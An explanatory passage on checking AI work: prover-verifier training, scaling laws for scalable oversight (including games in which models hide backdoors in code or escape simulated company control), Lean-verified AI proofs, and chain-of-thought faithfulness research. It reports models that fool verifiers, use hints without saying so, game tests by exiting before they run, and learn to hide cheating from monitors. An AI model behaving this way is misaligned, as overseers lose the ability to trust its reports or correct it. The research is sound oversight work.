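| A fixed verifier that people have proved sound (Amit and colleagues) | Holds for every question and every prover | How often the model can prove a correct answer |
| A trained verifier at an exact equilibrium (the theorems of Kirchner and colleagues and of Kim and Lee) | Holds for every argument the theorem allows | Whether training ever reaches the equilibrium |
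| A trained verifier in an experiment | Measured only against the provers tried | How it would fare against a different or stronger prover |

### How success changes with the capability gap

In 2024, Kenton and others had weaker language models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. As Hammond and Adam-Day summarise the results, judges did better after a debate than after hearing a lone adviser, but debate gave them only a limited advantage over judging unaided. Kenton's group suspected that this was partly because nobody had trained the models to debate. Later that year, Arnesen and others trained models to debate and found that training made the judges more accurate in debates but not with a lone adviser.

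Kirchner and colleagues varied the gap between prover and verifier by changing the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling, repetitive solutions. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well but explained them badly, and the verifier stopped improving from round to round. They suggest that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes. A verifier that can solve the problems without help also has less use for a clear explanation.

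Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent grows. They used Elo ratings, which predict results in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one lost. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had models play four different games against each other, rated them separately as overseers and as opponents, and fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability.

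| Game | What the overseen model tries to do | What happens as models become more capable | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid exposure by five villagers who discuss and vote | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that passes its tests | The models hiding flaws improve faster than those looking for them | 10.0% |
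| Wargames | Escape from a company's control in a simulation | Overseers improve, escaping models stay about the same | 9.4% |

The percentages are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues imagine a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and they choose the number of links that works best. Every link has to hold, so a chain of three links that each hold 80% of the time would hold only 51% of the time. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, and that models told to deceive behave like models that would deceive unprompted.

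The 51.7% for Debate can't be compared directly with the much lower figures for the other games, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. Debate is also the only one of the four games in which the overseer weighs arguments for a disputed claim. In Backdoor Code, the overseer has to find the flaw in a program from which the researchers have removed all the comments, so the result reflects how hard it is to inspect code without help. More capable models did better at this game because they produced working flaws more often, but those flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer.

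The figures therefore provide little evidence about an overseer who can demand a certificate. The check on the greatest common divisor is equally sound against a weak model and a far stronger one.

### Sound reasons or convincing ones

A trained verifier can score well by checking the steps of a solution, by recognising the style of dishonest solutions, or by solving the problem itself and ignoring the explanation. Training rewards all three methods when solutions are judged by their final answers, but the prover has an incentive to write valid steps only if the verifier checks them.

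Kirchner and colleagues found signs that the verifier could judge solutions by style rather than correctness. By the end of the first round, a very small model could tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's almost perfectly, probably from superficial features. By the last round it did little better than chance, so the verifier could no longer rely on such differences. With a different reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifiers didn't steadily become harder to fool.

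Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that model judges agree well with people on average but also favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A prover could learn to exploit any of these biases. Zhang and colleagues would therefore count a model's approval as evidence only if its false-pass rate stays below a fixed limit whatever strategy the prover uses.

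Changing one thing at a time would help show what a verifier relies on. A researcher could remove or falsify a necessary step while keeping the final answer, as with the missing addition in the library problem. A verifier that checks steps should then give a lower score. The researcher could also show the verifier only the answer. If the answer alone scores as high as the full solution, the explanation contributes nothing to the score.

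A different reader can also expose reasons that convince only the verifier the prover trained against. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the sneaky prover's solutions piece by piece, it usually gave at least one piece a very low score, even in later rounds when the other pieces looked sound. A stronger model could still see the errors that had exploited a small verifier's weaknesses. An overseer won't have a stronger reader if the prover is the most capable model available, but she can use readers that differ from the one used in training. The contractors in the main study were such readers, and their instructions were to judge the solution itself as well as the final answer.

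Fresh attackers can also test a verifier, but their failure proves less than a mathematical guarantee would. The attacks that failed against Kirchner and colleagues' larger verifiers each ran for up to 8,000 training steps. This shows that attackers of that kind would need a lot of training to fool those verifiers, but a more capable model might need much less.

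## Evidence from use in mathematical proofs and chains of thought

Most of the verifiers in those experiments learned from examples, but Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, follows fixed rules that people wrote. In 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of several famous, previously unsolved problems. AI models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but no comparable checker exists for that reasoning.

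### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people state a theorem and prove it in enough detail for a computer to check every step. To prove that every multiple of 4 is even, the author takes a number n = 4k and must supply a j such that n = 2j. Lean accepts j = 2k after checking from the rules of arithmetic that 4k = 2 × 2k, but reports an error if she supplies j = 3k.

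Nobody writes a long proof at this level of detail. Authors use shortcuts, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator expands them into a minimal language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks the expanded proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing its business. A dishonest author or a bug in the elaborator may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it, so a Lean proof is a certificate.

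The kernel is also software, and it has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Authors can also leave a gap on purpose, because Lean lets them mark an unfinished step with "sorry" or add their own assumption as an axiom. A checker has to look for both.

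Human referees have struggled with very long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales then had a computer check it, a project that took from 2003 to 2014.

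### What Lean leaves to people

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Software can help answer all but the first, which needs someone who understands the original problem.

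The Navier–Stokes problem is a good example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says its system proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed when pushed by a force, which the problem requires to be smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced infinite speeds in the related Euler equations, but with a badly behaved force. If the Lean version of the prize problem had left out the word "smooth",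 a flawless proof of it could still have left the prize problem unsolved.

An overseer can reduce this risk by using a statement that someone else wrote. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives Lean versions of all four statements whose proof the Clay Institute would accept as settling the problem. Members of the Lean community have suggested circulating "challenge files" that set the target statement in advance, because in bad submissions the author has often changed the theorem.

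### A correct proof beside a different explanation

OpenAI published a 166-page paper alongside the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the code doesn't confirm the paper.

The first example uses the school-level fact that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and was asked to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, but the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that her own argument was sound.

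In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds a function's derivatives of order m using those of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5 because its bound comes from a different calculation. This result is weaker, so the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's lemma. Another estimate in the paper differs from its Lean counterpart in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say readers should scrutinize the written proof as they would any other paper's, but they don't claim it is wrong.

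Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Two proofs would strengthen the case for the theorem, but they would be less help to readers who want to know why it is true, because the Lean code would verify a proof they can hardly read and not the one written for them. Kim and Lee's translator had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it kept the solver's answer but not necessarily its reasoning.

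Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. Their claim covers all mathematical texts, including ambiguous ones, so the commenters' reply to Wentworth applies here too. An author who has to make her paper checkable can write it from the Lean proof, lemma by lemma, and leave out anything she can't match to it.

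Even a faithful paper may teach people little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the AI's proof but found it very hard to learn from. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who expects it to become useful after serious rewriting.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

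On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs and clarifying the assumptions of some theorems. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI found the errors in an internal audit, and a company representative said that about half the results were published without full verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026)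 reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

Because the model attempted so many problems, the unformalised results deserve more suspicion than a single manuscript would. If it failed on 3,600 problems and 1% of the failed attempts looked right (invented figures), the collection would include 36 convincing but false proofs. Lean would reject nearly all of these, however many attempts the model made. But it would accept a correct proof of a statement easier than the original problem, so someone still has to check that the formal statements match the problems. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important.

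The quick corrections are a good sign about the company's audit, but we can't tell from them how many errors remain. An audit might find few errors because it was careful and the collection is sound, or because it was superficial and missed many errors in a bad collection.

### Certified claims that nobody fully understands

Later in 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs for two more of the Clay Institute's prize problems. One was the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for proofs that a theory used throughout particle physics is mathematically consistent and that it predicts no massless particles. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof of only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by the company confirmed that the Lean statement matched that part. They added that they did not claim to fully understand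 the accompanying 1,147 pages.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without a force.

| Claim | Lean code | Outside opinion on the Lean statement | Written account |
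|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI) | Hundreds of thousands of lines | Hansen thinks the code solves the problem | 166 pages, which differ from the code |
| Yang–Mills, first part (OpenAI) | About 1 million lines | Five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed the match | 1,147 pages, unpublished when the physicists reported |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge) | About 17 million lines | Two Lean organisations certified it | Four-page note |
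| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Released without a numerical certificate that the proof needs | None reported by late November | 79 pages |

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. Its statement uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, so Alpöge didn't write the statement he had to prove. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib tested the proof with several independent checkers. Two of these have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Before running the checkers, the testers converted the proof into an inert file so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

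Yet Alpöge admitted that he wasn't an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) quotes James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and he said mathematicians wanted to know why it was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

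Whether a proof needs an explanation depends on what someone wants to use it for. An engineer whose security system depends on the Riemann Hypothesis needs only certification that it is true. A mathematician who hopes to use the proof's ideas on another problem also needs an explanation, which she won't get from independent checkers, however many verify the proof.

### The abc dispute

For the abc conjecture, the author supplied a very long explanation but no certificate. The conjecture is about whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. In 5 + 27 = 32, the primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, which multiply to 30. Here c is larger than the product, which is unusual. The conjecture says that for any power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

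In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of about 600 pages, based on a new theory he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), his reputation led many mathematicians to expect the proof to be sound. They held workshops in 2015 and 2016 to learn the theory, but Mochizuki didn't attend, and the participants came away without understanding it.

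At that stage, the experts' failure to follow the proof was only weak evidence about whether it was correct, since they might also have failed to follow a sound proof written in unfamiliar mathematical language. The evidence changed in 2018, when Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix met Mochizuki in Kyoto and then identified a step that they said didn't follow, Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers. Mochizuki's argument keeps several copies of the same mathematical objects separate. Scholze and Stix treated the copies as identical and found that the inequality he needed no longer followed. He replied that the gap came from their simplification, not from his proof.

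Stix called the gap "serious" and "unfixable", according to The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs*. In 2020, Mochizuki's own institute nevertheless accepted the proof for publication in a journal he edits. The journal's editors said he took no part in the decision. Scholze said his view was unchanged.

An outsider can't settle this by reading the arguments, so she is in the position of Goldman's novice. She can see that the objection came from people with no stake in the theory, and that publication in Mochizuki's own journal is weaker support than acceptance elsewhere. She can also ask what other specialists think. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most regard the conjecture as unproved and the theory as faulty, though few will now discuss it publicly. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto who finds many of the theory's concepts useful, is organising a research year for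 2027 and 2028 to bring specialists together on the wider subject.

A Lean proof could end the argument. The abc conjecture takes only a few lines to state, and both sides agree on what it says, so hardly anyone would dispute the formal statement. Formalising the proof would also require stating exactly when two copies count as the same. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June list Mochizuki's theory among its projects and mark several others as completed, but not this one. A stalled project wouldn't prove Scholze and Stix right, because formalising a sound theory of this size could also take years. But their case would get stronger the longer the proof stayed stuck at the disputed corollary while other parts went through.

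In 2020, Scholze challenged Lean users to check the proof of a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's because he wasn't entirely sure of it. A team led by Johan Commelin settled his doubts by verifying the proof in Lean with only minor corrections. The team did this without fully understanding the proof, whereas no workshop could have verified Mochizuki's theory without fully understanding it.

### Testing what a chain of thought leaves out

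OpenAI accompanied its 722 manuscripts with abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. Such summaries come from a chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. This text is faithful only if it describes what actually produced the answer.

To test whether a model's chain of thought gives its real reasons for an answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

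In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, with questions from 13 sets of reasoning tasks. They biased the prompts either by having the user suggest an answer or by making option A the correct answer to every worked example. When the suggested answers were wrong, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned it.

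One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without biased examples, the model correctly explained that shooting from outside the eighteen is part of soccer. When all the examples had the answer A, and A was "implausible" for this question, the model said that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. Nothing in its explanation showed that the order of the options had mattered.

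Those models wrote a few sentences of reasoning when asked. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, do better but still leave out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint and counted how often a model that switched to the hinted answer reported using the hint. They corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

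| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted using the hint, all six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| Admitted it when the hint came from unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. The models were also less likely to mention a hint they had used when the question was harder. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

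The Anthropic researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded incorrect answers with a particular marker. The models learned to exploit the marker on over 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An overseer relying on the models to report this cheating would have missed nearly all of it in those settings.

These tests show that a model left out a reason that the researchers had planted, but they don't identify reasons that nobody planted. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the text. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

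### Why the text is still useful

A model can use a professor's tip without writing anything down, but it is harder for it to hide a long calculation that it needs to write out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test with clues that were hard to decode. The models almost always wrote out the decoding, even when they didn't say that the clue had influenced them. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that, on tasks that required written reasoning, models needed substantial help to hide what they were doing, such as detailed instructions or repeated training against the monitor.

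A monitor can also catch much more misbehavior if it reads a model's chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before its tests ran. A weaker model caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

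However, punishing a model for what it writes can destroy this advantage. When the OpenAI team penalised chains of thought that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. The model changed only its stated reasons, whereas Nguyen expected experts to change their work when outsiders judged their stated reasons. An overseer who wants to use the text as evidence therefore has to avoid training the model to make the text look good.

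A model's mention of a forbidden hint is stronger evidence than its failure to mention one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used the hint, and that it mentions the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it and never otherwise. A mention then proves that the model used the hint, but the absence of one lowers the chance only to 43%. Over ten separate uses, the monitor would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one admission. That figure holds only if the omissions are independent, and a model that had learned to conceal one kind of cheating would probably omit it every time.

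Results from one model may not hold for the next. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared many models and found that those that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable. An overseer therefore needs to repeat these tests on each new model before relying on the model's written reasoning.

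### One result, two questions

The Navier–Stokes proof also led to a dispute about where it came from. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had gained access to that work. OpenAI denies that they saw any of it before its public release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

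Rechecking the Lean code can't show whether the agents found the argument or copied it, because the theorem would be true either way. The 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged while solving the problem are better evidence. A message that drew on the unpublished work would be strong evidence of copying, but finding no such message wouldn't rule copying out, since models often use information without mentioning it. An overseer who wants to know why an agent acted faces the same difficulty. Proving that the agent's claim is true wouldn't reveal its motive, and its chain of thought can provide evidence of the motive but not certainty.
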